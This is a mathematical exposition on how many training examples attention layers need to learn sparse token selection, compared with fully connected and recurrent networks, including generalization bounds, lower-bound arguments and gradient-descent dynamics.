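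The number of samples needed also depends on $k$ through the norms, which grow exponentially with $k$ for an arbitrary rule. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, because an arbitrary rule has $2^k$ separate labels to learn.

Edelman and colleagues also show that if there is no limit on the norms, capacity must grow at least as fast as $\log T$. For example, ten inputs of 1,024 bits each can be arranged so that each position shows a different one of the $2^{10}$ possible patterns across the ten inputs. Whatever the labels, one position matches all ten, and a head that attends to it fits them perfectly. Ten examples therefore provide no protection against overfitting, and each doubling of $T$ raises that number by one.

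The logarithmic bound assumes that the positional encodings are fixed. Edelman and colleagues caution that training them may bring back a linear dependence on $T$, since a trained table can give every position its own score. Covering $T$ independent scores between $-R$ and $R$ to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $(R/\varepsilon)^T$ entries, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to $T$. The covering argument then fails to give a logarithmic bound, but this does not prove that a learner needs that many examples. If the scores depend on position alone, the head's output is a weighted average whose weights are the same for every input. Averaging the values at $s$ positions drawn at random according to those weights approximates the output well for moderate $s$. There are at most $T^s$ such draws, so the bound returns to $s \log T$.

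The theorem doesn't cover how training finds the weights. It guarantees that a bounded-norm head with low training error will also do well on new inputs, but gradient descent might never reach a low training error, or might reach one with much larger weights. The covering argument gives a logarithmic dependence on $T$ for both AND and parity, since the weights for both have norms polynomial in $k$. But training may fail on parity, because single positions don't provide the clues that make AND easy to find.

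### The experiment on a hidden three-way AND

To test whether trained networks follow the predicted scaling, Edelman and colleagues trained a Transformer layer on random strings of $T$ bits, each labeled with the AND of three hidden bits. As they increased $T$, the training set size needed to avoid overfitting grew sublinearly, consistent with $\log T$.

Information theory gives a lower bound on the number of examples this task requires. With uniformly random bits, the label is 1 in an eighth of examples and carries about 0.54 bits of information on average. No learner can therefore reliably identify three positions among 1,000 from fewer than about 50 examples, or among 2,000 from fewer than about 56. A learner that needed a number of examples proportional to $T$ would need twice as many for 2,000 positions as for 1,000.

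The result is good evidence against linear growth. It is weaker evidence for logarithmic growth, because slowly growing functions are hard to tell apart over any range of lengths that is practical to test. Between $T = 100$ and $T = 1000$, both $\log T$ and $T^{0.18}$ grow by about half. AND is also a favourable case for gradient descent, since each relevant bit is correlated with the label. The theorem leaves open whether training can find a solution that generalises from few examples. The experiment shows that it can, but only for an easy rule like AND.

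Trauger and Tewari later simulated sparse majority, where the label is the more common value among a few hidden bits, and report that the results support their own theory. As with AND, every relevant bit is correlated with the label.

### Bounds without the logarithm

Trauger and Tewari removed $T$ from the bound. Edelman and colleagues approximate a linear function on the $mT$ tokens in the training set, so their bound depends on the number of tokens. Trauger and Tewari approximate the weight matrix itself, which makes the approximation accurate on every possible token.

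One of their three covering lemmas works as follows. Take a matrix with $d$ columns and $h$ rows, in which the absolute values of all the entries add up to at most $B$. Draw $s$ entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute values, and average the draws with the right signs and scale. By a result known as Maurey's sparsification lemma, some outcome of this procedure lies within $B/\sqrt{s}$ of the original matrix. There are at most $(2dh+1)^s$ outcomes, so for tokens of length at most 1 the logarithm of the covering number is at most

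$$\frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2} \log(2dh + 1) .$$

Neither $m$ nor $T$ appears in this bound, but it requires a stricter measure of the matrix's size, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This sum is at least as large as the sum of the row lengths, and up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as large when the entries are spread evenly.

Any method needs about $k \log_2 T$ labels to find $k$ hidden positions, so a bound for this task must depend on $T$. Here $T$ does not appear explicitly, but the bound depends on it through the norms. If the norms stay fixed while the input grows, softmax eventually spreads its weight over the irrelevant positions. The bound still holds, but for a class of functions that no longer contains the target. Longer inputs may also require longer positional encodings, which increase $d$.

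According to Trauger and Tewari, an earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues (2022) also does not depend on the input length $T$, but it does depend on the number of parameters. Such bounds grow in proportion to the number of parameters and only logarithmically with the norms. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a bound based on parameter count multiplies the number of examples needed by a million, whereas a norm-based bound multiplies it by the squared norm times the logarithm of a million, which is about 14. The norm-based bound is better only if training keeps the norm reasonably small.

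Later papers improved other parts of the formula. In *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, Truong (2024) proved length-independent bounds for single-layer Transformers in which the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, without the extra factor of $\log m$. These bounds are tighter when the weight matrices have low rank. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) bounds the excess risk, or how much worse the trained network is than the best one in its class. According to Sakai and Imaizumi, the excess risk shrinks like $1/m$, so halving it takes twice as many examples instead of four times as many.

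Sakai and Imaizumi themselves went after the exponential dependence on depth. They split each weight matrix into a few strong directions, which they cover as a low-rank matrix, and a weak remainder, which they cover by its norm. The dividing line can differ from matrix to matrix, and anyone applying the bound can choose it after training. For $L$ layers whose matrices have rank at most $r$ and bounded spectral norms, they compare the leading factors in the gap like this:

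| Bound | Leading factor in the gap | Dependence on $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | $C_{\text{layer}}^L L^{3/2} \sqrt{rd}$ | Logarithmic |
| Trauger and Tewari | $C_{\text{layer}}^L L^{3/2} \sqrt{r}\, d$ | None |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | $\sqrt{rLd}$ | Logarithmic |

With 12 layers and $C_{\text{layer}} = 2$, the third factor is about 49,000 times smaller than the first. The comparison uses worst-case inequalities to convert the older norms into ranks, so it does not show that the new bound is better for every trained network. If the matrices have full rank, the new factor becomes $\sqrt{L}\,d$, whose square is proportional to the number of parameters, so the bound amounts to a parameter count.

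Sakai and Imaizumi also computed adapted versions of the leading factors from the released weights of small BERT models, an early family of Transformers for language. Their factor grew more slowly with depth and width than the one derived from Edelman and colleagues. The purely rank-based version was the best choice for every matrix. But Sakai and Imaizumi expect the full bounds to be vacuous at this scale, meaning the guaranteed gap would exceed the largest possible error. The bounds are therefore more useful for comparing how the number of examples needed scales than for predicting that number for a real Transformer.

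The same tools apply when each input specifies which of its tokens are relevant. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues refined the covering bounds for this problem and proved that a single-layer Transformer with at least $k$ heads can learn it from a number of examples that depends on $T$ only through powers of $\log T$. Their learner picks the weights with the lowest training error within a norm limit. It needs the error at only one randomly chosen output position per example, not at all $T$.

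The theorem of Edelman and colleagues gives an upper bound on the number of examples attention needs, but no lower bound for fully connected networks. Linear models trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty) can also pick out a few relevant coordinates from a number of examples logarithmic in $T$. Showing that attention has an advantage therefore requires a separate proof that fully connected networks need more examples. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved this for named tokens, with a lower bound proportional to $Td$.

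## Why a fully connected first layer pays for every coordinate

When each input specifies which positions matter, a fully connected network needs every column of its first-layer weights, because the next input may specify any token. Researchers have used this to prove lower bounds on the number of first-layer neurons and on the number of training examples. Both kinds of bound involve $Td$, the number of data coordinates in $T$ tokens of $d$ numbers each. The bounds on training examples hold for any number of neurons.

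### Inputs that a narrow layer confuses

The smallest case has two tokens of one number each and a first layer with a single neuron, which computes $x_1 + x_2$. The inputs $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ both give zero, so the network gives the same answer for both. If the list names position 1, the right answers are 1 and −1, so the network is wrong by at least 1 on one of the two inputs. Changing the weights only changes which inputs give the same value.

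The same thing happens whenever the first layer has $m < Td$ neurons. Some nonzero vector $v$, made up of $T$ tokens, then has no effect on any neuron, so adding a multiple of $v$ to the input leaves the first layer's output unchanged. Depth and the choice of activation function make no difference, because the later layers receive only that output.

Sanford and colleagues used this in 2023 to prove a worst-case bound. They consider tokens of length at most 1, lists of $k \le T/2$ positions, and networks that must come within $1/(2k)$ of the correct average on every input. Suppose the first layer has fewer than $Td/2$ neurons. The tokens from position $k$ onwards have more than $Td/2$ coordinates in total, so some lost direction $v$ is zero on the first $k - 1$ tokens. Scale $v$ so that its longest token, at some position $j$, has length 1. For any given list, the first layer produces the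 same output for $v$ and $-v$. But if the list contains positions $1, \dots, k-1$ and $j$, the correct averages are $v_j/k$ and $-v_j/k$, which are $2/k$ apart. The network must therefore be off by at least $1/k$ on one of them, which is twice the permitted error, so the first layer needs at least $Td/2$ neurons.

### How large the error is on average

A worst-case bound leaves open the possibility that the bad inputs are rare. Wang and colleagues therefore bounded the average error for Gaussian tokens and random lists. They proved that any fully connected network with at most $Td - 1$ neurons in its first layer has an expected squared error of at least

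$$\frac{T - k}{Tk(T-1)} .$$

A Gaussian input has an independent random component of variance 1 along the lost direction $v$. The network's output cannot depend on this component, but the target does, because the target is an average of tokens and $v$ has at least one nonzero token. The formula is a lower bound on how much of $v$ a random list includes.

By itself, this is a very weak guarantee. For $T = 200$, $k = 3$ and $d = 5$, the sizes in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the bound is about 0.00165. A network that always answered zero would have an error of $d/k$, or 1.67. So the theorem rules out perfect accuracy with 999 neurons, but it does not rule out a network of that size removing 99.9 percent of that error.

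The proof gives more than the theorem states, though. A layer with $m$ neurons loses at least $Td - m$ perpendicular directions. The input's components along them are independent, so their contributions to the error add up, and the error is at least

$$\frac{d}{k} \left(1 - \frac{m}{Td}\right) \frac{T-k}{T-1} .$$

With 500 neurons the error is at least 0.82, about half the error from always answering zero. With 175 neurons it is at least 1.36. The error can therefore stay small if the network is slightly too narrow, but not if it is far too narrow.

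The comparison is with 175 neurons because the attention layer in the experiment has that width, with five numbers for the token and 170 for the positional encoding. Sanford and colleagues proved that an attention layer can represent the task with a width of order $d + k \log T$. At 200 tokens, a fully connected layer needs 1,000 neurons, less than six times the attention layer's width. At 20,000 tokens it would need 100,000, while each positional encoding would grow only from 170 to about 318 numbers if its length stayed proportional to $\log T$.

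The logarithm comes from limited numerical precision. Sanford and colleagues show that, with exact real numbers, a width of order $d + k$ is enough at any input length. They also prove that the width times the number of bits per entry must be at least proportional to $k$, because the list can influence the attention scores only through the query vector. The width that attention needs therefore grows with the size of the list, but hardly at all with the length of the input.

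Some tasks need a larger layer. Sanford and colleagues also consider a task in which the network must decide, for each number in the input, whether it and two others add up to zero modulo a given number. A single attention layer can solve this task only if the product of its width, precision and number of heads grows almost in proportion to $T$. Attention compares tokens in pairs, which suits token selection but not a search for triples.

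### A smaller width is not less arithmetic

A fully connected layer with 1,000 neurons holds 1,000 numbers for the whole input, while an attention layer of width 175 holds 175 numbers at each of 200 positions, or 35,000 in total. For the same sizes as before, the full costs are roughly these:

| $T = 200$, $k = 3$, $d = 5$ | Attention | Fully connected first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 175 | 1,000 |
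| Numbers held for one input | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| Weights | 31,500 | 1,003,000 |
| Multiplications, one list per input | 102,000 | 1,003,000 |
| Multiplications, one list at every position | 20 million | 1.6 million |

With a single list, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as the fully connected first layer. When every position has its own list, attention needs about 12 times as much as that layer, because it computes 200 scores for each of 200 queries. The comparison understates the fully connected network's arithmetic because the table leaves out its later layers, which still have to do the selecting.

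It also favors attention, because something has to turn each list into a suitable query vector. Sanford and colleagues use a feedforward network as a lookup table for this, and there are 1,313,400 possible lists of three positions among 200. Wang and colleagues point out that this network can be far wider than the attention layer. They replace it with an explicit formula and provide the resulting encoding as part of the input. They expect that a Transformer with several narrow layers could compute the formula, but they do not prove it.

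The fully connected layer's disadvantage is largest in its number of weights, because both its width and its number of columns grow with $T$. Sanford and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and used vectors of 128 numbers in its attention heads. A fully connected layer that preserved 2,048 such vectors would need 262,144 neurons and about 69 billion weights.

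### Why extra neurons do not replace examples

A first layer with $Td$ neurons can copy the entire input. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that standard training on too few examples can still produce a layer that loses most of the input.

Their lower bound already applies to a very simple version of the problem. Each input has $T$ Gaussian tokens and names one position $t$, chosen at random. The target is

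$$y = \theta^\top x_t ,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length 1 that is the same for every position. The network receives $t$ in any form it likes and can pass it straight to the later layers. Those layers can be arbitrary and may even contain attention. Only the first layer has to be fully connected.

Training adds an L2 penalty, also called weight decay, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and keeps them small. Suppose training reaches a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. The weights $w$ of a neuron affect the loss only through the products $w^\top x^{(i)}$ with the $n$ training inputs, so the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of those inputs. The condition for a neuron is then

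$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, x^{(i)} + \lambda w = 0 , \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = -\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, x^{(i)} ,$$

where the $c_i$ are numbers and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Every neuron's weight vector is a combination of the training inputs. If part of a new input is perpendicular to all of them, no neuron responds to it, even in an infinitely wide layer.

The same is true of the network with the smallest first-layer weights among those that fit the data to a given accuracy, because any part of $w$ perpendicular to the training inputs would make $w$ larger without changing the fit.

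The rest is geometry. The $n$ training inputs span $n$ of the $Td$ dimensions. To predict $y$, the first layer has to preserve one direction for each position $t$, namely the vector with $\theta$ in block $t$ and zeros everywhere else. Averaged over positions and over possible choices of $\theta$, the training inputs cover a fraction $n/(Td)$ of the squared length of this vector. The remaining fraction is unpredictable, so for at least one $\theta$ the expected squared error is at least

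$$1 - \frac{n}{Td} .$$

The target has variance 1, so always answering zero gives an error of 1. With $T = 100$ tokens, $d = 10$ and 500 examples, the error is at least 0.5, however wide the network is. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 900 examples. With 200 tokens, 500 examples leave an error of at least 0.75. The bound is only a minimum, so 1,000 examples may not be enough for 100 tokens.

A learner given the structure of the problem would need ten examples, because each gives a linear equation, $\theta^\top x_t = y$, and ten such equations determine the ten entries of $\theta$. The fully connected layer has 100 separate blocks of weights, one for each position, and what it learns about $\theta$ in one block does not carry over to the others.

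### Transformers and recurrent networks on the same problem

The upper bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues for a Transformer with $k$ heads also depends on how hard the target is to compute. If a feedforward network with $h$ neurons can compute it from the named tokens, and the researchers clip very large outputs, the excess error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{h\,k(d+k) + k^3 + k d^2}{n}} ,$$

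up to logarithmic factors, which are the only place where $T$ appears. The terms with $h$ come from learning the function of the named tokens, and the others from learning to retrieve them.

In the example above, $k = 1$, $d = 10$ and two ReLU neurons can compute a linear target. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound for the Transformer is then about 12,300 examples for an error of 0.1. This is more than the 900 examples that the lower bound requires of a fully connected network with $T = 100$. The two theorems do not prove an advantage for the Transformer until $T$ is well above 1,000, and probably not until $T$ is much larger still once the ignored factors are included. The upper bound is probably also pessimistic. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues put the information-theoretic minimum on the order of $kd$ examples, and suggest that a close study of training could bring the upper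 bound nearer to it.

Recurrent networks share weights but don't need attention, so they can help separate the effects of the two. A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and applies the same weights at each step to update a memory of fixed size. When one list applies to the whole input and the network receives it with every token, the network can check whether the current position is on the list and, if so, copy the token into memory. It therefore has to store only $k$ tokens. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that recurrent networks, like Transformers, can learn this version of the task from a number of examples that grows only with powers of $\log T$. Weight sharing is therefore enough, for this version, to avoid the extra examples that a fully connected network needs.

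A recurrent network has more difficulty when every position has its own list, because a later list can name any earlier position. Sanford and colleagues show that the memory must then have at least $(T-1)/2$ bits, even if each list names one position and each token is a single number. Suppose the first half of the input consists of values of $+1$ and $-1$. If two different sequences leave the memory in the same state, and a later list names a position where they differ, the network gives the same output for both and is wrong on one of them. The memory therefore needs a different state for every sequence. Their argument is somewhat longer and also covers networks that read the input several times.

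Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that even with a larger memory, the number of examples is a bottleneck. A recurrent network needs weights of size roughly $\sqrt{T}$ to solve this version, while memorising $n$ training examples takes weights whose size grows only as a power of $n$. A learner biased towards small weights will therefore memorise the examples if $n$ is below some small power of $T$.

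| | One list for the whole input | A list at every position |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with $k$ heads | Powers of $\log T$ | Powers of $\log T$ |
| Recurrent network | Powers of $\log T$ | At least $T^c$ |
| Fully connected network | At least $Td$ | At least $Td$ |

The exponent $c$ is positive, but the proof does not give a useful value for it, so the recurrent lower bound could be far below $T$ at practical lengths. The table also combines different kinds of learner. The Transformer bound assumes a learner that minimizes training error within a norm limit, while the lower bounds assume learners that favor small weights.

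### What the networks did in experiments

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also trained all three architectures, with $d = 10$ and one named position per list. They counted how many examples each needed to reach a fixed test error, averaged over five runs, and the ordering agreed with the theory. When every position had its own list, both fully connected and recurrent networks needed many more examples as the input grew. With one list for the whole input, recurrent networks came close to Transformers, and the number of examples they needed grew much more slowly with $T$ than for fully connected networks.

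The agreement is only qualitative. The target error was 0.7 in the harder version and 0.02 in the easier one, so the counts for the two versions can't be compared. The networks also trained on a stream of fresh examples, so slow learning counted as a need for more data. Finally, the optimiser was AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for every weight, so its updates are not simple combinations of the training inputs and the argument about the span of those inputs does not strictly apply.

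An earlier experiment by Sanford and colleagues is harder to explain with these theorems. They used 1,000 training examples, each with 20 tokens of four numbers, and the correct output at every position was the average of three tokens. They compared an attention layer with a fully connected network of 256 neurons and an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) with two layers of 800 units. Over five runs of each, only the attention layer did well on new examples, and varying the architectures did not change the outcome.

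The task had only 80 data coordinates. The fully connected network had more than three times that many neurons and more than twelve times that many examples, so neither lower bound predicts its failure. The LSTM's 1,600 units also easily exceed its memory bound of about 10 bits. The lower bounds therefore leave out part of the difficulty. One likely omission is that the fully connected network received the lists as positional encodings mixed in with the data, so it had to learn how one part of the input selects from another. The theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues assumes the network already has this ability.

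### Learners that treat every direction alike

Rotation invariance, a much older idea, explains why fully connected networks have this problem, and the explanation does not depend on weight decay. A learner is rotation-invariant if its predictions stay the same when any rotation $Q$ is applied to every training and test input. Gradient descent on a fully connected network has this property when the initial first-layer weights are independent Gaussians. The first layer computes $Wx = (WQ^\top)(Qx)$, and $WQ^\top$ has the same distribution as $W$. Each first-layer neuron's gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it rotates with the data. Momentum and weight decay preserve this symmetry.

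A rotation-invariant learner cannot take advantage of a target that depends on few coordinates, because rotating the inputs generally makes the target depend on many. Suppose the inputs are $T$ Gaussian numbers and the target is $x_{17}$. For this learner, the target is no easier to learn than $\beta^\top x$ with a random direction $\beta$. The $n$ training labels determine only the part of $\beta$ that lies in the span of the training inputs. The rest is equally likely to point either way, so the best guess for it is zero. The expected error is therefore at least $1 - n/T$, which is 0.98 with 1,000 coordinates and 20 examples.

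The classic result of this type comes from Andrew Ng's 2004 paper *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. He proved that the number of examples any rotation-invariant learner needs in the worst case grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs. In 2021 Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora found a much larger gap in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* between rotation-invariant learners and convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the input. In one of their tasks, the label depends on whether the first or second half of the input has the larger sum of squares. A convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that does not grow with the input dimension $D$, while every rotation-invariant learner needs on the order of $D^2$.

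Applied to named positions, the same symmetry gives a stronger bound than $1 - n/(Td)$. In the original coordinates, the $T$ target directions are copies of one vector $\theta$ in different blocks. To a rotation-invariant learner they might as well be $T$ random perpendicular directions in $Td$ dimensions. An example that names position 17 measures only the 17th. Suppose we told the learner all the other directions. The 17th would still be a random direction in the remaining $Td - T + 1$ dimensions, and the learner would have only $n/T$ examples of it on average. The expected error is therefore at least

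$$1 - \frac{n}{T(Td - T + 1)} .$$

For $T = 100$ and $d = 10$, the denominator is 90,100 instead of 1,000, so 500 examples leave an error of at least 0.99. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues get the smaller denominator because they allow the later layers to be chosen with full knowledge of $\theta$, so only the first layer limits the network. Their bound covers more networks, but the rotation argument is closer to ordinary training from a random start.

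### Which assumptions matter

Both arguments rely on independent Gaussian coordinates, which vary equally in all $Td$ dimensions. Real data usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If all the tokens in the example lay in the same two-dimensional plane, the whole input would vary in only 200 dimensions, and 200 examples could span them. The bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues would then not rule out learning from more than 200 examples. The relevant quantity is therefore closer to the number of directions in which the data vary than to the number of coordinates.

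Both arguments also require the first layer to be fully connected. They do not cover a first layer that applies the same weights to each token separately, even if all the later layers are fully connected. Putting attention after a fully connected first layer does not help, because the first layer has already discarded the information. The result depends on whether the network shares weights across positions before it mixes their contents.

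The L2 penalty is easier to replace, for instance with an L1 penalty, which favours solutions where most weights are exactly zero. The L1 gradient depends on the signs of individual weights, and so on the choice of coordinate axes. With this penalty, the learner is no longer rotation-invariant, and its weights do not have to lie in the span of the training inputs.

When the hidden subset is fixed, minimizing the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In the example with 1,000 coordinates and the target $x_{17}$, a linear model that fits the data with the smallest L1 norm typically finds the right coordinate from around 20 examples. With the same number of examples, the model with the smallest L2 norm still has an error of about 0.98. For logistic regression, a linear method for predicting yes-or-no labels, Ng proved that with an L1 penalty the number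 of examples needed grows logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs.

The advantage extends to nonlinear rules. The $k$ ReLU neurons that compute a parity of $k$ hidden bits need nonzero weights on only $k$ inputs each, so the L1 norm of the first layer need not grow with $T$. Covering arguments like those for attention then show that the number of examples needed for the best network within a suitable L1 limit grows logarithmically with $T$. With unlimited computation and a fixed subset, attention therefore has no advantage over fully connected networks in how the number of examples grows with $T$. The gap appears only when the fully connected network trains in a way that ignores the coordinate axes. Finding the best network within the L1 limit may still be very hard, particularly for parity.

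Sparse initialisation also breaks the symmetry. Suppose each neuron starts with nonzero weights on 100 random inputs out of 1,000. The chance that these include three particular relevant inputs is about one in 1,030, so a layer of 10,000 neurons would contain about ten such neurons, each starting with 97 irrelevant inputs instead of 997. Edelman and colleagues (2023) use this approach for hidden parities. Sparse initialisation avoids the rotation argument, but not the argument about the span of the training inputs. If training continues with an L2 penalty until the gradient is zero, the weights end up in that span wherever they started.

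Neither method solves the problem of named positions, where there are no irrelevant coordinates to remove. An L1 penalty could help if $\theta$ had only a few nonzero entries, since the network could then ignore some coordinates within each token. But the network would still have to learn to read each position separately. With 100 positions and 50 examples that name one position each, about 60 positions are never named. A network that shares its weights across positions can read the tokens there correctly, because it learned $\theta$ from the positions that were named.

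## How gradient descent teaches attention to select named tokens

The bounds on the number of examples attention needs do not establish whether training succeeds. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds suitable weights when the target is the average of $k$ named tokens. Because their proof uses the population gradient, it bounds the number of training steps needed but not the number of examples.

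### From 43,050 weights to two numbers

The proof starts with one-hot positional encodings. The query vector then contains a string of $T$ zeros and ones, with a one at each named position. With $T = 200$, $k = 3$ and $d = 5$, the attention matrix $A$ is $205 \times 205$ and the value matrix $V$ is $5 \times 205$. Together they have 43,050 weights, which all start at zero.

Every set of $k$ positions is equally likely. By this symmetry, the gradient changes all the diagonal entries in the position-position block of $A$ by one amount and all the off-diagonal entries by another. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output, and this fixes the ratio between the two amounts. The blocks that would mix positions with token contents don't change, because the tokens are symmetric around zero and the contributions of $X$ and $-X$ cancel. Because the token's coordinates are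 independent, everything in the gradient for $V$ cancels except a common change to the diagonal of the token block.

If the matrices have this form at one step, they have it at the next, so throughout training

$$A(t) = R(t) \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I - \tfrac{1}{T}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V(t) = \alpha(t)\, \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \end{bmatrix} .$$

The score gap $R$ is the amount by which a named position outscores any other. The value scale $\alpha$ is the factor by which the head multiplies the tokens it averages. A perfect head has $\alpha = 1$ and infinite $R$.

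Write $a$ for the combined attention weight of the $k$ named tokens, which is $k/T$ at the start and approaches 1 as $R$ grows. The loss, half the expected squared error, is then

$$\frac{d}{2} \left( \frac{(1 - \alpha a)^2}{k} + \frac{\alpha^2 (1 - a)^2}{T - k} \right) .$$

The first term is the error from giving the named tokens too much or too little weight. The second is the error from irrelevant tokens that get some weight in the average.

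### How the two numbers change

Only the value scale $\alpha$ changes in the first step. While the values are all zero, changing the attention weights has no effect on the output, so the gradient for $A$ is zero. The gradient for $V$ is nonzero because even a plain average of all 200 tokens contains a little of the three named ones. The value scale then climbs towards 1 over roughly $T/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size. With uniform attention, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 lowers the loss only from 0.833 to 0.821.

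Once $\alpha$ is positive, the score gap can grow. In each step it increases by

$$\eta\, \frac{\alpha d}{k(T-1)}\; a(1-a) \left( 1 - \alpha\, \frac{Ta - k}{T - k} \right) .$$

Because of the factor $a$, growth is slow at first, when the named tokens hold only 1.5 percent of the attention, and speeds up as their share rises. By a rough calculation, this stage takes about $T^2/(\eta d)$ steps, 40 times as many as the value scale needed. Attention stays nearly uniform for most of those steps, then shifts quickly to the named tokens. Together they hold half of the attention, or $1/(2k)$ each, when $R$ reaches $\ln\frac{T-k}{k}$, which is 4.2 here.

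Meanwhile the value scale $\alpha$ overshoots. When the named tokens have only half of the attention, the head's average is too small, and doubling the values corrects it. This adds little error because the random contributions of the 197 irrelevant tokens largely cancel. With $a = 1/2$, the loss is 0.21 for $\alpha = 1$ but only 0.013 for the best value, $\alpha = 1.97$. If $\alpha$ rose much further, the last factor in the formula would turn negative and attention on the named tokens would shrink. Much of the proof is needed to show that $\alpha$ never gets that high.

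The last stage is slow. Let $\ell = 1 - a$ be the attention still on irrelevant tokens. Near the end, $R$ increases by an amount proportional to $\ell^2$ per step, because saturation makes the softmax less sensitive by a factor of $\ell$ and the remaining error is also proportional to $\ell$. Since $\ell$ is proportional to $e^{-R}$, it falls by an amount proportional to $\ell^3$ per step, so $1/\ell^2$ grows at a constant rate. The loss is proportional to $\ell^2$, so it falls like $1/t$, and halving it requires doubling the total number of steps.

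Wang and colleagues prove these limits for reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ with one-hot encodings, up to constants:

| Stage | Steps needed, at most |
|---|---|
| $\alpha$ rises close to 1 | $\frac{T}{\eta} \log\frac{d}{\varepsilon}$ |
| Attention on each named token reaches $\frac{1}{2k}$ | $\frac{T^2}{\eta} \log T$ |
| Loss falls to $\varepsilon$ | $\frac{T^2 d}{\eta\, \varepsilon} \log\frac{dT}{\varepsilon}$ |

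The slow ending comes from the training itself, not from the proof technique. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related task and finds upper and lower bounds that both fall like $1/t$. The score gap there grows only like half the logarithm of the number of steps.

### Random encodings and longer inputs

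One-hot encodings need a width of $T + d$. To reduce the width to order $d + k \log T$, Wang and colleagues use nearly orthogonal encodings and draw a new random set at every step. The loss compares the target with the head's output averaged over all suitable sets. Averaging restores the symmetry that a single fixed set would break, because flipping the sign of an encoding coordinate or swapping two coordinates leaves the average unchanged. The position block of $A$ is now $R(t)\, I$, so a position's score is $R(t)$ times the inner product of its encoding with the query's encoding.

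For constant $k$ and encodings whose overlaps are bounded by a constant $\delta < 1/10$, the number of steps is at most of order

$$\frac{T^{(2 - 2\delta)/(1 - 3\delta)}}{\eta} + \frac{T^2 d}{\eta\, \varepsilon} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Without overlaps, the first exponent would be 2. At $\delta = 0.05$ it is about 2.24, and it approaches 2.57 as $\delta$ approaches 0.1. The second term is the same as for one-hot encodings and dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small.

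After training, the head works with any suitable set of encodings, including one fixed set, because its weights don't depend on the vectors of particular positions. For the same reason it can handle longer inputs. If training on length $T_1$ has brought the loss down to $\varepsilon$, the loss on a longer input of length $T_2$ is at most of order

$$\left( \frac{T_2}{T_1} \right)^2 \varepsilon ,$$

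provided the encodings are long enough for $T_2$ positions. Twice as many irrelevant tokens attract about twice as much stray attention, and the loss grows with its square. The guarantee therefore weakens on much longer inputs, unless further training increases the score gap.

For the experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a head with $T = 200$, $k = 3$, $d = 5$ and encodings of length 170. They drew a fresh batch of 256 examples at each step (an appendix gives 128) and trained for 100,000 steps. The training loss approached zero, and its reciprocal grew linearly, as the $1/t$ law predicts. The weight matrices aligned with the directions in the theorem, although training was free to change every entry.

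The agreement holds even outside the conditions the theorem covers. The step size was 1 for the first half of training, while the theorem allows at most 0.14 at these sizes. Two random encodings of length 170 typically overlap by about 0.08, so a random set of 200 would almost certainly include many pairs above the theorem's limit of 0.1.

The head was then tested on inputs of 250, 300, 350 and 400 tokens. With random encodings, the loss on all four lengths came close to zero after about 10,000 steps. With a fixed set of encodings, training also succeeded at length 200, but the loss on the longer inputs never fell below 0.15. For comparison, always answering zero gives a loss of 0.83 by the theorem's measure.

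In this test, the longer inputs also contained position vectors that the head with fixed encodings had never been trained on, because the researchers drew 400 encodings in advance and used only the first 200 in training. A head with random encodings is trained on new vectors at every step. A second test supports the idea that unfamiliar positions were the main problem. When the inputs stayed at 200 tokens but named 5 to 8 positions instead of 3, the loss eventually approached zero with either kind of encoding, though more slowly with the fixed set.

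Wang and colleagues did not train a fully connected network for comparison. The "cannot" in their title rests on the lower bound on width, which applies only to first layers with fewer than $Td$ neurons (here 1,000). Their experiment therefore shows that attention can learn the task, but not that a wide fully connected network fails to. Sanford and colleagues and Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues both compared the two architectures directly in their experiments.

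### How much of the task the encoding solves

In the one-hot case, the query vector marks every named token with a one and every other token with a zero. A model that multiplied each token by its mark and added up the results would have only the factor $1/k$ left to learn, and could learn it from one example. The nearly orthogonal encoding also separates named tokens from the others, though less transparently. Its inner product is exactly 1 with every named position and, for $\delta$ below 0.1, less than 0.125 in absolute value with every other position. The formula for this encoding inverts a $k \times k$ matrix for each list.

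The model still has to learn to match positions with positions, increase the score gap, and pass tokens through unchanged. The theorem shows that gradient descent can teach it this through a softmax, even though the loss is not convex. This involves no search among subsets. All the weights move along two known directions, so the difficulty is how fast they move.

Merging the query and key matrices also matters, because if they were separate and both started at zero, the gradient of each would contain the other as a factor and neither would ever move. A practical Transformer avoids this by starting from random weights, but that breaks the exact symmetry the proof relies on. Wang and colleagues also trained the merged matrix from random starting weights and report similar results.

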